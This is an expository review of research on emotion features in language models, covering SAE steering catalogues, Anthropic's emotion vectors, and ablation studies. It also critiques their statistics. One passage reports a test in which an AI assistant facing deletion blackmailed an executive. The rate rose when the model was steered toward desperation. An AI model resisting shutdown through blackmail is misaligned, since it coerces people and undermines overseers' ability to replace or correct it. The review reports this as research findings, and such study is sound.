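One Llama feature promotes "Comedy", "comedy" and "comedian", and Qwen rated its tokens 10 out of 10, but two of the three scenes it produced read as embarrassment. Presa and Oliveira tentatively attribute this to a link between comedy and cringing. A different feature, from the narrower Llama SAE at the same layer, has almost the same top tokens on Neuronpedia, and neither list suggests embarrassment. A "beauty" feature, also rated 10, produced awe instead of aesthetic appreciation. The successful awe feature was rated only 7.

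The first Llama feature Presa and Oliveira used for boredom produced sadness in 5 of 7 runs. Here, checking the feature with the logit lens would have revealed a warning sign, since it promotes "tired", "defeat", "bleak" and "depressing". In Gemma, a sadness candidate with a rating of 10 produced boredom in both runs at coefficients of 400 and 800, and sadness only at 1,200. Presa and Oliveira conjecture that training suppressed different emotions in the two models, but they did not test this. The two emotions may just be easy to confuse, because a bored character and a sad one can both sit listlessly by a window.

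Amplifying a feature that activates on an emotion can also fail to produce that emotion. The Llama feature that responded most distinctively to the handwritten scenes of confusion promotes the words "street", "city" and "sidewalk". Amplifying it produced scenes about being lost in a city, and the jury classified none of them as confusion. Presa and Oliveira at first concluded that Llama's training prevented it from expressing confusion, but they abandoned that idea when the logit-lens search found feature 88159.

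In the most worrying result, the jury chose "confusion" in 6 of 7 runs when Llama was steered with feature 120000, a control picked without regard to its meaning. The text was incoherent, and the jurors had to pick one of the 12 emotions because the prompt had no "none of these" option.

The successful confusion result is hard to trust because text damaged by strong steering can pass for confusion. Feature 88159 needed a coefficient of 14, the highest for any of the first 12 emotions in Llama. The feature for aesthetic appreciation produced that emotion in all three runs at a coefficient of 8, but produced confusion in all three at 14. Presa and Oliveira think the two emotions lie close together inside the model, and point out that a Gemma candidate for aesthetic appreciation also drifted to confusion. But damage from strong steering would explain these results without any special link between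 the two emotions. Feature 88159 does promote relevant words, which counts in its favor. Presa and Oliveira used two random features and acknowledge that a proper baseline would take about 50. Steering with that many at a coefficient of 14 would show how often damaged text passes for confusion.

### Joy and adoration from several features

None of the single Llama features that Presa and Oliveira tried reliably produced joy or adoration, so they tried five combinations for each. The best combination for joy was the excitement feature at a coefficient of 8 plus a feature for a reverent, grateful first-person voice at 4.5. For these tests, they asked each juror whether the scene primarily expressed the emotion. All 15 answers for this combination, across three scenes, were yes. Used alone, the excitement feature produced excitement and the voice feature produced a reverent tone.

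Steering toward adoration used three features, one for romance, the same one for a reverent voice, and one for a "show, don't tell" style. The style feature came from comparing ordinary narration with scenes in which Llama was told to convey emotion through the body and senses without naming it. With all three features, jurors answered yes for adoration in 12 of 15 cases and yes for joy in 3. Without the style feature, adoration stayed at 12 but joy rose to 8. Those 20 yeses came from 15 pairs of answers, so in at least five cases a juror must have said that the same scene primarily expressed both emotions.

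The experiment shows only that adding these directions together produces joyful text. Presa and Oliveira take the results as evidence that some emotions in Llama are combinations of simpler parts. But any direction can be written as a sum of others, and Llama may not build joy from excitement and reverence when it writes a happy scene without steering. Recording whether both features fire on ordinary joyful text would test this more directly.

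The search could also have missed a joy feature. It favored features that promote joy words, so one that works by setting a scene, as the awe feature does, might have ranked too low to test. Presa and Oliveira mention that single features could produce joy in Llama under other judging rules. In Gemma, feature 935 was enough on its own, with 10 of 12 yeses for joy. It was also the best candidate for adoration, with 6 of 12.

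They also tested the reverent voice on questions about Llama's inner life. Another feature, 96419, is associated with the standard assistant voice ("As a language model, I do not…"). Turning it down at ten different strengths never stopped Llama from denying that it had feelings. When they also turned up the reverent voice, 1 answer in 25 described first-person experience without a disclaimer, and 9 in 25 contained a lyrical or autobiographical passage.

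They call feature 96419 "RLHF-loaded", after reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the methods for turning a base model into an assistant. The name isn't well justified, because the SAE learned this feature from the base model, so the direction was probably there before Meta trained Llama as an assistant. And if steering with two features makes a model write lyrically about itself, that doesn't reveal a hidden feeling.

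### What the coverage figures count

Presa and Oliveira report that they could produce all 27 emotions in Llama and 23 of 27 in Gemma. Both totals include the first 12 emotions. The totals for the other 15 depend heavily on how the jury judged them:

| Emotions and question to the jury | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| First 12: which of these 12 emotions dominates? | 12 | 12 |
| Other 15: does the scene primarily express this emotion? | 12 with one feature, 2 with combinations, 1 partial | 3, plus 5 partial |
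| Other 15: which of these 15 emotions dominates? | 15 | 11 |
| Other 15: could the scene plausibly evoke this emotion? | 13 | 11 |

The headline figures of 27 for Llama and 23 for Gemma are the sums of the first and third rows. With the yes-or-no question in the second row, the totals are 26 for Llama and 15 for Gemma. Presa and Oliveira also report 27 of 27 for Llama on that question, but that includes disgust, for which the best feature got only 6 yeses out of 10.

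Llama got 27 of 27 emotions under the forced choice, but only 23 of them came from single emotion features. Of the last 15, 11 came from single emotion features, joy came from a combination, and three came from features for a first-person voice. One of those three was disgust, which oddly came from feature 96419, the assistant voice. In Gemma, eight of the last 11 emotions came from emotion features, and fear and disgust came from voice features. For envy, the remaining emotion, a coefficient of 1,600 made Gemma produce words for envy without a coherent scene. Leaving out envy, Gemma's total from single emotion features is 20.

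Presa and Oliveira explain Gemma's rise from 3 emotions to 11 by its style. They say Gemma tends to suggest an emotion through imagery, while Llama names it, so a juror who must choose from a list will recognize Gemma's emotion but may not agree that the scene primarily expresses it. The word counts give this some support, since Llama used words for the target emotion 1.89 times as often as Gemma on the last 15 emotions. But some of the increase must come from extra attempts. For the emotions that had failed, Presa and Oliveira tried six coefficients instead of two, with three runs at each, and added the voice features.

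The forced choice is also easier than it looks, because the list of 15 leaves out the first 12 emotions. Jurors could not choose sadness for a scene meant to show empathic pain, horror for one meant to show fear, or excitement or satisfaction for one meant to show joy. A list of all 27 would be a harder test, especially for similar emotions.

In the last row of the table, Llama surprisingly did worse on the most lenient question, probably because the rows cover different sets of steered scenes. If so, we can learn little about which question is stricter by comparing the rows.

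### How much weight the hits can bear

Most features were tested in two to seven runs. For 3 hits out of 3, the 95% Wilson interval (the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well) is about 44% to 100%. The lower end is 34% for 2 out of 2, the usual result in Gemma, and 65% for 7 out of 7. Some larger scores are no stronger as evidence. The 10 out of 10 scores for fear, nostalgia and entrancement in Llama each come from five jurors' answers on only two scenes.

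Selection makes the problem worse. A feature that produces its emotion only half the time will still score 2 out of 2 in a quarter of tests. If researchers try two such features at two coefficients each and keep the best result, they have about a 68% chance of finding at least one perfect score. Presa and Oliveira chose among candidates and coefficients in this way, and they don't report new runs for the ones they selected.

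The catalogue argues that chance can't explain its results. If jurors picked at random among 15 emotions, at least three of five would agree on the target only 0.27% of the time. This figure is correct but irrelevant, because jurors who read the same text don't pick at random. If they did, the random feature's score of 6 out of 7 for confusion would be almost impossible. A better comparison would be how often the jury finds each emotion in scenes written without steering or steered with random features, but the catalogue's tables don't include that.

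Presa and Oliveira did not compare the jurors' verdicts with people's, so it is also unclear how well they match human judgment. Agreement among the jurors varied a lot between tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.28 for the yes-or-no question about Gemma's last 15 emotions and 0.77 at best.

Some of the text counted as hits was poor. When Presa and Oliveira steered Gemma with the anger feature on French, Spanish or German prompts, it produced strings like "and and and angry angry angry". Partly for this reason, 11 of Gemma's first 12 features scored 8 out of 8 across four languages. Llama usually kept to the language of the prompt. Presa and Oliveira write that nine of Llama's 12 features also scored 8 out of 8, but their table shows only five.

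*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) does include human judgments. It used SAEs for Llama and Gemma to build what it calls emotion spaces, and found that features from them could predict how people perceive emotion in several languages and steer the models' emotional expression. This makes it more plausible that SAE features capture something people would recognize as emotion, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with the jury about the scenes that Presa and Oliveira's features produced.

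The Llama results are also harder to interpret because Presa and Oliveira applied an SAE trained on the base model to the instruction-tuned one. He et al. had tested this kind of transfer by replacing layer 15's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Prediction loss rose by 0.162 in the base model and by only 0.090 in the instruction-tuned model on chat data, though they caution that chat may simply be more tolerant of errors. Lieberum et al. also found that SAEs trained on base Gemma worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned model as SAEs trained on it directly. Both results are averages over all kinds of text, so a few badly represented emotions would hardly affect them.

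The mismatch matters little for the successful features, since Presa and Oliveira steered the instruction-tuned model and could see the results there. It matters more for the features they failed to find. They found a joy feature in their Gemma SAE, which was trained on the instruction-tuned model, but no single joy feature passed their original test in their Llama SAE, which was not. This difference may have more to do with the SAEs than with how the two models represent joy.

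Researchers could fairly easily check whether a combination is still needed with a different dictionary by repeating the search for joy in another SAE. Neuronpedia hosts one that Andy Arditi trained on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, at the same layer (15) and with the same number of features. A related SAE at layer 11 has a feature labeled ["shame"].

### An SAE trained only on emotion stories

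*LLM Emotions* trained its own small SAE, with 2,304 features, for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B instead of searching a general dictionary. The training text was 24 stories written by the model, two for each of 12 emotions, such as "happy", "tense" and "bored". The prompts forbade the model to use the emotion word or its synonyms. The stories came to 14,252 tokens, whereas Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on at least 4 billion.

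The project's main claim is that each emotion has its own features, with no overlap between emotions, but its method guarantees this result. For each pair of emotions, it kept only the features that fired on one and never on the other, then measured the overlap between the two remaining sets, which has to be zero. Two sets of stories about happiness would also show zero overlap. When the project compared the emotions using all the features, they were nearly identical, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.99.

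Each emotion has only two stories, so a feature that fires only on the "alert" stories might represent a character, a setting or a turn of phrase rather than alertness. The SAE was also trained only on emotional stories, so its features have to represent the differences between them. Its results can't show that emotion features would arise in a dictionary trained on general text, where a limited number of features must cover every other subject too.

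The project steered the model with two directions calculated from the average activations for each emotion, one for valence and one for arousal (how calm or agitated an emotion is). It did not steer with any SAE feature, so its results can't show whether its features cause emotional writing. A better test is now possible because the SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released include general-purpose SAEs for the same model at almost the same depth, with up to about a million features.

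## What makes an emotion feature fire: words, described situations or a speaker's state

The passages used to label a feature tend to be emotional in several ways at once. For example, the message "I'm heartbroken, my dog died this morning" contains a word for an emotion and attributes that emotion to the speaker. It also describes an event that would sadden most people, whether or not they said so. The reply will probably be gentle and a little sad, and the speaker will probably stay sad for a while, even in later messages about something else. A feature that responds to only one of these things would still fire on the message, and "sadness" would look like a good label for it.

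A feature that responds to emotion words would fire on a dictionary entry for "despair" but not on a message from a user who describes an eviction without mentioning how they feel.

### Pairs of texts that separate the triggers

Telling these five triggers apart requires pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. The college-fund pair below is shortened from one in Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of texts written for this kind of test. The other pairs are invented.

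| Possible trigger | Pair of texts | Where to read the feature |
|---|---|---|
| An emotion word | "The word 'furious' has seven letters." / "The word 'curious' has seven letters." | On "furious" and "curious" |
| An emotion attributed to someone | "Ana is furious and Ben is calm. Ana sits down." / "Ana is calm and Ben is furious. Ana sits down." | On the second "Ana" |
| A situation that implies an emotion | A man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. / He finds that the fund has grown by 4%. | On the news about the fund |
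| The tone of the text about to be written | "My dog died today. What should I say when we bury him?" / "My dog died today. How do I cancel his insurance?" | On the last token before the reply |
| A lasting state | The same remark about a bus timetable, from a speaker who has just lost their job / from one who has had an ordinary day | On the remark |

The two texts about Ana contain the same words, so a feature that only detects emotion words should activate equally on the second "Ana" in both. The texts about the dog describe the same sad event but need replies in different tones. The remark about the bus timetable is identical in both versions, so any difference in activation must come from what the model represents about the speaker.

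One pair of texts is rarely enough to show what makes a feature fire. A feature that separates the two college-fund texts might respond to the theft itself or to the angry scene likely to follow. A feature can also have more than one trigger.

### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

The most thorough tests of this kind are in the April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues, which used emotion vectors, not SAE features. Its appendices contain no SAE results, only a credit to co-author Wes Gurnee for early exploration of emotion-related dictionary features.

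Sonnet wrote the stories used to derive the 171 vectors. The prompt prohibited each emotion's name and its direct synonyms, and required Sonnet to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting.

The ban makes it unlikely that a vector detects only the emotion's name, but Sonnet didn't follow it perfectly. One of the printed "happy" stories describes a laugh as "surprised and delighted", and "delighted" is one of the 171 emotion words. The stories also rely on stock gestures. Characters wipe their hands on their jeans in the printed examples for "nervous", "guilty" and "desperate", so those vectors may partly represent fidgeting.

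The method also works on models other than Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applied it to two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main axis along which their emotion vectors differed correlated with valence at up to 0.76 and 0.83. The vectors therefore separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, but this result doesn't show which of the five triggers activates them.

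### Situations that imply an emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 prompts, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In one, a user's dog has died after 14 years. In another, a user unemployed for 18 months has just received an eviction notice. The vector for the intended emotion generally matched the model's activations well.

The prompts do contain some emotional language, though. The guilt prompt includes "I feel terrible", the anger prompt includes "I want to scream", and the prompt for "loving" contains "grateful", another of the 171 words.

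The readings also came from the last token before the reply, where a response to the user's situation is hard to separate from preparation for the answer. The "loving" vector was active on all twelve prompts, including one in which a user says someone is breaking into their apartment. Nothing in that message is loving, so at least part of the reading probably reflects the caring reply to come.

A more controlled test changed only the dose in a user's message. The user says they just took some Tylenol, their pain is gone and they feel great, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version and 8,000 mg, a life-threatening amount, in the other. In early layers, the "terrified" vector's readings did not clearly differ at the digit that changed. In later layers, the reading was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was widest just before the reply.

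Both versions contain the same emotion words, and the user claims to feel great in both, so neither the words nor the stated feelings can explain this result. It could reflect the danger of the situation or the alarmed reply that the danger calls for. The difference between the versions began to appear while the model was still reading the user's message, which suggests that the situation is the cause, although a model can start preparing its answer before the message ends.

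### Negation and whose emotion it is

Whether a reading reflects an emotion word or the speaker's state can depend on the layer. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who say they are feeling an emotion with users who say they are not. At the emotion word, early layers gave similar positive readings in both cases, but by the late layers the reading for the negated version had fallen to nearly zero.

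Early layers behaved more like word detectors, while later layers also used the rest of the sentence. SAE features should show a similar pattern, since each SAE is trained on activations from a particular layer. An "anger" feature from an early layer may fire on "not angry" even if a feature from a later layer with the same label does not.

To test attributed emotions, the researchers wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. When the text returned to a calm friend, for example, activation of the "calm" vector was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. A detector of emotion words would not show this pattern, because those words are in the earlier sentence. The model seems to retrieve earlier information about a person when that person is mentioned again.

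Sofroniew and colleagues also made vectors from dialogues in which they varied the two speakers' emotions independently. The vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's emotions. Steering Sonnet with the vector for fear in the other speaker made it offer reassurance ("You're safe"), while steering it with the vector for fear in the current speaker made it write as if it were frightened.

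Neither set was specific to the user or the Assistant, the character Claude plays in conversations. Dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar vectors. An SAE might likewise learn one feature for a speaker's own fear and another for the other person's fear. Both could fire on conversations involving a frightened person, and both could be labeled "fear".

### The user's tone and the reply's tone

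The researchers tried to separate the user's emotion from the reply's by using eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, a user happily announces that they have put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. In another, a user complains about having to write yet another boring report.

Emotion readings on the last token of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings on the last token before the reply, so the vectors were not just carrying the user's mood forward. Sonnet then wrote the first 20 tokens of each reply. Emotion readings on those tokens had a correlation of 0.87 with the readings just before the reply, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the end of the user's message.

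This is good evidence that the vectors respond to the tone of upcoming text, but the 0.87 correlation may overstate how well they predict it. The "loving" vector rose before all eight replies. If Sonnet's replies usually have the same emotional profile, with "loving" high and "angry" low, a correlation across all the vectors will be high even if the readings don't predict differences between replies. Calculating the correlation separately for each emotion, across many more than eight prompts, would test this.

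The three correlations are also hard to interpret together. If they all came from the same readings, correlations of 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the third to at most about 0.59, and the reported value is right at that limit. The 0.11 more likely comes from a different set of readings.

### The search for a lasting state

The emotion vectors mostly tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the current phrase or the next one. They generally didn't persist the way a person's distress does when they receive terrible news and then talk about something else.

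In one experiment, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the "happy" reading still differed between the two versions throughout the description of the party. But the party is about the marriage, so the earlier information is still relevant. A stricter test would follow the opening with an unrelated remark, such as one about a bus timetable.

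Sofroniew and colleagues then looked directly for a signal of a speaker's mood that would be present on every token. They trained a classifier on the model's activations during a character's turns to recognize which of 15 emotions the character was feeling. A preamble stated the emotion, and the character then expressed it, hid it, chatted about a neutral topic, wrote a story about a different emotion or discussed someone else's feelings.

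The classifier's accuracy on examples it had not seen ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with 6.7% expected by chance. It was most accurate when the character was discussing someone else's emotion and least accurate on neutral topics.

These scores have two simpler explanations than a lasting state. First, the preamble names the emotion, and the model's attention can retrieve it from there at any time. Second, most of the dialogues were written by a model that had been given the character's emotion, so the wording may contain hints of it. The neutral-topic condition rules out such hints, because the researchers added preambles to existing neutral conversations. Accuracy was lowest in that condition, at 39%.

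The classifier then did badly on ordinary documents. Even its strongest readings were very weak, and the passages that produced them had little recognizable emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of its training data. They conclude that if the model represents a character's lasting mood, it may use a form that a linear classifier can't detect, or it may store the mood with earlier tokens and recall it when needed.

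During this search, Sofroniew and colleagues also found vectors for emotions that a situation suggests but a speaker doesn't show. The "anger" version fires when people write "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in contexts where they might well be angry. Steering with these vectors usually made characters deny the emotion, and it had little effect on how often Sonnet resorted to blackmail in a test. The researchers therefore call them "emotion deflection" vectors rather than detectors of concealed emotion.

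The SAE features for "hidden struggle" and "fake smiles" in Claude Mythos Preview need the same caution.

### Texts with the emotion words removed

Other researchers have tested models with public weights on text that contains no emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used 96 short vignettes that evoke eight emotions through events and behavior alone. One conveys grief through a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a photo and a small urn across from the woman's seat. The study also used 96 texts on the same topics with no emotional content.

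Keeman tested six Llama and Gemma models using linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) rather than SAE features or story-based emotion vectors. In all six models, the probes separated emotional from neutral texts perfectly. They also gave low scores to vivid descriptions without emotional content, so they weren't just detecting rich detail.

Identifying the particular emotion was harder. Performance on texts without emotion words was 4.6% to 6.7% lower than on texts with them in the two smallest models, and 1.1% to 1.9% lower in the larger ones. These results show that the models do more than detect emotion words.

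The probe results don't show that the models represent the emotion whenever they read a text like the ones tested. The prompts asked the models to classify the emotion, and the answer had to come right after the text, so the probes may partly have picked up the models preparing to write an emotion word.

*AIPsy-Affect* extends the collection to 192 emotional vignettes and pairs each with a neutral version that keeps the characters, the setting and most of the objects. In the emotional version of the college-fund vignette, a father has thrown the papers on the floor, the balance is zero and his brother's signature is on six withdrawals. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, the papers are sorted on a table and the six transactions are automatic deposits.

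Keeman found no emotion words in the vignettes. A standard sentiment word list still distinguished the vignettes from their neutral versions, partly because of words such as "wrong", "death" and "died". A classifier trained on emotional Reddit posts also rated the vignettes as more emotional than the neutral versions, but it identified the right emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of texts that contained emotion words.

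The matched pairs therefore rule out emotion words as the trigger, but the features could still be responding to death, theft or betrayal instead of the emotion. Keeman's design can test this because it combines each of the eight emotions with six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal and medical failure. An anger feature should fire on anger vignettes of all six kinds, but not on a grief vignette about financial betrayal. A betrayal feature should fire on that grief vignette, but not on anger vignettes that involve no betrayal.

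### Emotion or situation

This distinction is central to Peiris's objection that Anthropic's emotion vectors may track situations. On this view, the "terrified" vector responds to the 8,000 mg dose because the dose is dangerous and the model has learned to associate danger with terror.

Peiris's main example is Mythos Preview's attempt to prove something that couldn't be proved. The reading for "desperate" rose while the model was genuinely trying and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. The readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that satisfaction makes no sense because the model had achieved nothing, and that a change of situation from "stuck" to "finished" explains the whole sequence.

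That argument is weak, because people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Their feelings depend on how they see their situation, even when they see it wrongly. The sequence fits both accounts.

Peiris's stronger, more general point is that averaging stories about human emotions will find a direction related to those emotions even if the model organizes its activity around something else, such as how many options are left. Keeman's combinations of emotions and situations could help, because the two accounts lead to different predictions when the emotion changes but the kind of situation doesn't. But anger and grief about the same betrayal still involve somewhat different events, so the test can help decide between the two accounts but probably can't settle the question.

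### Which triggers researchers have tested on SAE features

Keeman recommends the *AIPsy-Affect* texts for SAE research but doesn't run them through an SAE, and there appears to be no published test that does. The existing evidence on SAE features is much patchier than the evidence on vectors:

| Trigger | Emotion vectors and other probes | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion word | Tested with negation at different layers | Some evidence from people's ratings of words, but no test that separates a word from its meaning in context |
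| Attributed emotion | Tested with 16 two-person scenarios | No controlled test |
| Implied situation | Tested with scenarios, changed doses and vignettes | Some evidence, but no test with matched pairs |
| Tone of upcoming text | Tested with eight prompts | No controlled test |
| Lasting state | A classifier failed to find one convincingly | No controlled test |

The features in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* predicted people's ratings of words, which links them to vocabulary. This result doesn't show whether they would also fire on a description of a scene that contains none of those words.

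The clearest example of a feature firing on an implied emotion is the sadness feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on "John feels". But the prompt attributes a feeling to John, implies what it is and sets up an emotion word as the next word, so at least three of the triggers could explain the result.

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) comes closer to a systematic test. It used SAE features to study how models infer emotions from people's accounts of their own experiences, with a prompt that ends in "the emotion implied is:". This shows which features are active when a model infers an emotion on request, but they could include features that help produce the next word, which should be the name of an emotion, as in the sadness example.

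*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) searched for emotion features by comparing emotional passages with neutral ones. Of 16,384 features at one layer, 310 fired strongly on emotional text and hardly at all on neutral text. A grief passage activated features for loss, absence, loneliness, memory, love and physical heaviness. Loss and absence are situations rather than emotions, and heaviness is a bodily sensation, so simply comparing emotional and neutral text groups features with different triggers together as "emotional features".

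The catalogue by Presa and Oliveira can't show what makes an emotion feature fire, because they chose most of its features for the text those features make a model write. This includes the features that set a scene without naming the emotion.

A proper test would be fairly easy to run, because the vignettes, the models and suitable SAEs are all public. For example, Gemma 2 9B has a layer-31 feature labeled "grief and mourning", and Keeman's original vignettes convey grief through bereavement, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. If the feature fired on all three, "grief" would be a good label. If it fired only on bereavement, "mourning" would be better. If it fired on none of them but fired on "mourning" in a list of words, it would be a word detector.

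### Represented emotion and felt emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues describe their findings as evidence of "functional emotions". They mean that the model behaves somewhat like a person influenced by an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts help cause this behavior.

An experiment with an early version of Sonnet 4.5 supports the claim that emotion vectors influence the model's behavior. The model played a company's AI assistant that was minutes away from being wiped and learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it with the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and steering it with the "calm" vector reduced it to zero.

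The paper recommends reading the results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts, not that they feel emotions the way people do. It does not conclude that Sonnet felt desperate. It also lists differences from human emotion: the model has no body, has no detectable lasting state, and uses the same vectors for the Assistant, the user and fictional characters.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term for what language models have. In their view, the two main functions of emotions are to interpret a situation in light of what matters to the individual and to reorganize how the individual responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions about it and makes a person more likely to flee.

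They accept that Claude detects emotional significance flexibly. But they object that each emotion in Claude has one consistent vector, whereas brain imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. They think a consistent fear vector looks more like the learned meaning of "fear" than an emotional process.

This comparison is weaker than it seems, partly because each vector is an average over about 1,200 stories, which hides how much the model's activity varies from story to story. Testing whether it varies as much as human brain activity would require comparing individual cases. In addition, the main review cited looked for activity in distinct brain regions, while an emotion vector is a pattern spread across thousands of numbers.

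Their argument about reorganization is more serious. They point out that Anthropic measured what Claude wrote and preferred, but not whether an emotion changed how it processed information. They go too far in asserting that no such change takes place because each run of the network has a fixed structure. The steps are fixed, but how much each token attends to earlier tokens depends on the text, so a representation of fear could in principle direct attention toward threats.

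When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview toward frustration or paranoia, the model deliberated more. This resembles a change in decision speed, but it isn't the lasting change across several systems that Goldenberg and Gross ask for. Researchers could look for that kind of change by amplifying a fear feature and measuring whether the model attends more to threatening words, and whether the effect outlasts the steering.

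Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body or even conscious feeling for emotion, and they would say that a future language model has emotions if it met their standard. Meeting it would show that the model has something that works like an emotion, but not whether the model feels anything.

A grief feature that fires on a description of a funeral doesn't show whether the model feels grief. People write differently when they are grieving, so a model that represents grief can predict their words better, whether or not it feels anything. A model that did feel grief would presumably need similar representations to understand the same texts, so it would also have grief features that fire on funerals.

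The vectors in Sonnet also respond in much the same way to a character in a story, a user and the Assistant. If firing were enough for feeling, the model would feel the emotions of every character it reads about. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, describes one interpretation in which emotion vectors are evidence of what models have learned to imitate and don't count in favor of consciousness. It also discusses the possibility that emotional representations are an integrated part of whatever kind of subject a model creates within a conversation.

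A feature that fired only for the Assistant's own emotions, and stayed active after the topic changed, would be harder to explain as reading comprehension. It could still be explained as role-play, because a model has to keep track of a character's mood to play that character well.

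## What happens when emotion features are removed or transplanted

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Bangzhao Shu, Arinjay Singh and Mai ElSherief removed features for six emotions in seven models, copied them from one text into another, and made them stronger or weaker. They wanted to explain why language models recognize fear, joy and sadness fairly well but often miss disgust and surprise.

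### The models, the texts and the question

The seven models are Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, and four versions of Gemma 3 (base and instruction-tuned models at 4B and 12B). The researchers used public SAEs for the residual stream at every layer, with about 16,000 features per layer for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama.

The 9,870 texts come from four datasets labeled by the people who felt the emotion. One of these datasets comes from *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2019), in which each participant was given an emotion and asked to complete a sentence such as "I felt joy when" with an event that had caused it. The label therefore records what the writer felt, which a reader can't always work out from one sentence.

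Each prompt gave the model a text and ended with "the emotion implied is:". The researchers compared the logits of six words ("anger", "disgust", "fear", "joy", "sadness" and "surprise") and took the word with the highest logit as the model's answer. They measured the features at the prompt's last token, where the model predicts the emotion word.

### Choosing about 251 features per model

Shu, Singh and ElSherief first dropped every feature that fired on fewer than 1% of the texts. For each emotion, they then averaged each remaining feature's activation over the texts labeled with that emotion and kept the 10% of features with the highest averages.

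A feature can be active and still have little effect on the output, as the John prompt showed in Claude 3 Sonnet. Each feature was therefore ablated separately to measure how much the logit of the emotion's name changed.

Some features changed all six logits by similar amounts. One in Gemma 2 2B, listed in an earlier version of the paper and labeled "colons and their associated structures", affected five of the six emotions, presumably because the prompt ends in a colon. A feature like this affects the output but doesn't help the model choose between emotions.

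To remove such features, the researchers calculated how evenly each feature spreads its effect. If wₑ is the change that ablation causes in the logit for emotion e, the share of the effect that falls on e is

pₑ = |wₑ| / Σ |w|

where the sum covers all six emotions. The normalized entropy of the shares is

H = −(Σ pₑ ln pₑ) / ln 6

The normalized entropy of a feature's effect is 0 if the whole effect falls on one emotion and 1 if all six get an equal share. For example, a hypothetical feature might have a share of 0.9 for fear and 0.02 for each of the other five emotions. The fear term is −0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.095, and the other five add 5 × 0.078 ≈ 0.391. Dividing the total of 0.486 by ln 6 ≈ 1.792 gives about 0.27.

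To choose a cutoff, the researchers fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores of all the candidate features and kept the features that were more likely to belong to the curve centered on lower scores.

This filter is good at removing features like the one for colons, but worse at separating similar emotions. A feature that affects only anger and disgust, and both equally, has an entropy of ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.39, which is much closer to 0.27 than to 1, so it may well be counted as selective. The formula also doesn't distinguish positive effects from negative ones. A feature that raises "anger" and lowers "disgust" by the same amount scores the same 0.39 as one that raises both, although only the first helps the model tell them apart.

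In the last step, the researchers ranked the selective features by effect and ablated the strongest ones together, starting with one and going up to 30. They kept the smallest set beyond which adding features made little difference. This left an average of 251 features per model, or 3.3 per emotion in each layer that had any.

Fear had the fewest features per layer, and their average effect was strong. Disgust was the most diffuse, with more features that each had a weaker effect.

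### Removing the features

Ablating features tests whether the model's answer depended on them. Shu, Singh and ElSherief took the texts that a model had classified correctly, ablated all the features selected for each text's emotion at one layer, and counted how often the answer changed to a different emotion. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the earliest emotion features changed fewer than 20% of answers, while ablating those in the final layers changed around 80%.

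Losing 80% of the correct answers after removing a handful of features is a large effect. The rise toward the output is less informative, because late features sit between all the earlier processing and the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) with a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace". Disrupting the words, an attention head or a later neuron breaks the circuit, so all of them are necessary. But restoring the neuron alone repairs it, because the neuron already contains the result of the earlier steps. A feature near the output can therefore have a decisive effect even if most of the processing that recognized the emotion happened several layers earlier.

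The early-layer flips are harder to interpret without a control, because any ablation disturbs the model a little and some answers are so close that they will flip whichever features the researchers remove. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* compares flip rates between layers and between emotions, but not with the flip rate from ablating random features that were equally active.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared removing emotion vectors with removing random sets of directions in two small Qwen models. They calculated eight emotion vectors in each model and removed the parts of the activations that lay along them while the model classified tweets as positive or negative. For each tweet, they adjusted the emotion removal so that it changed the activations by the same amount as the random removal. Removing the emotion directions lowered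 accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On sentences from movie reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Those results come from emotion vectors on a different task, so SAE features might do much better in the same comparison. Random features would probably not flip 80% of answers in the last layers of Gemma 2 9B, but they could plausibly account for a good part of the flips in the early layers.

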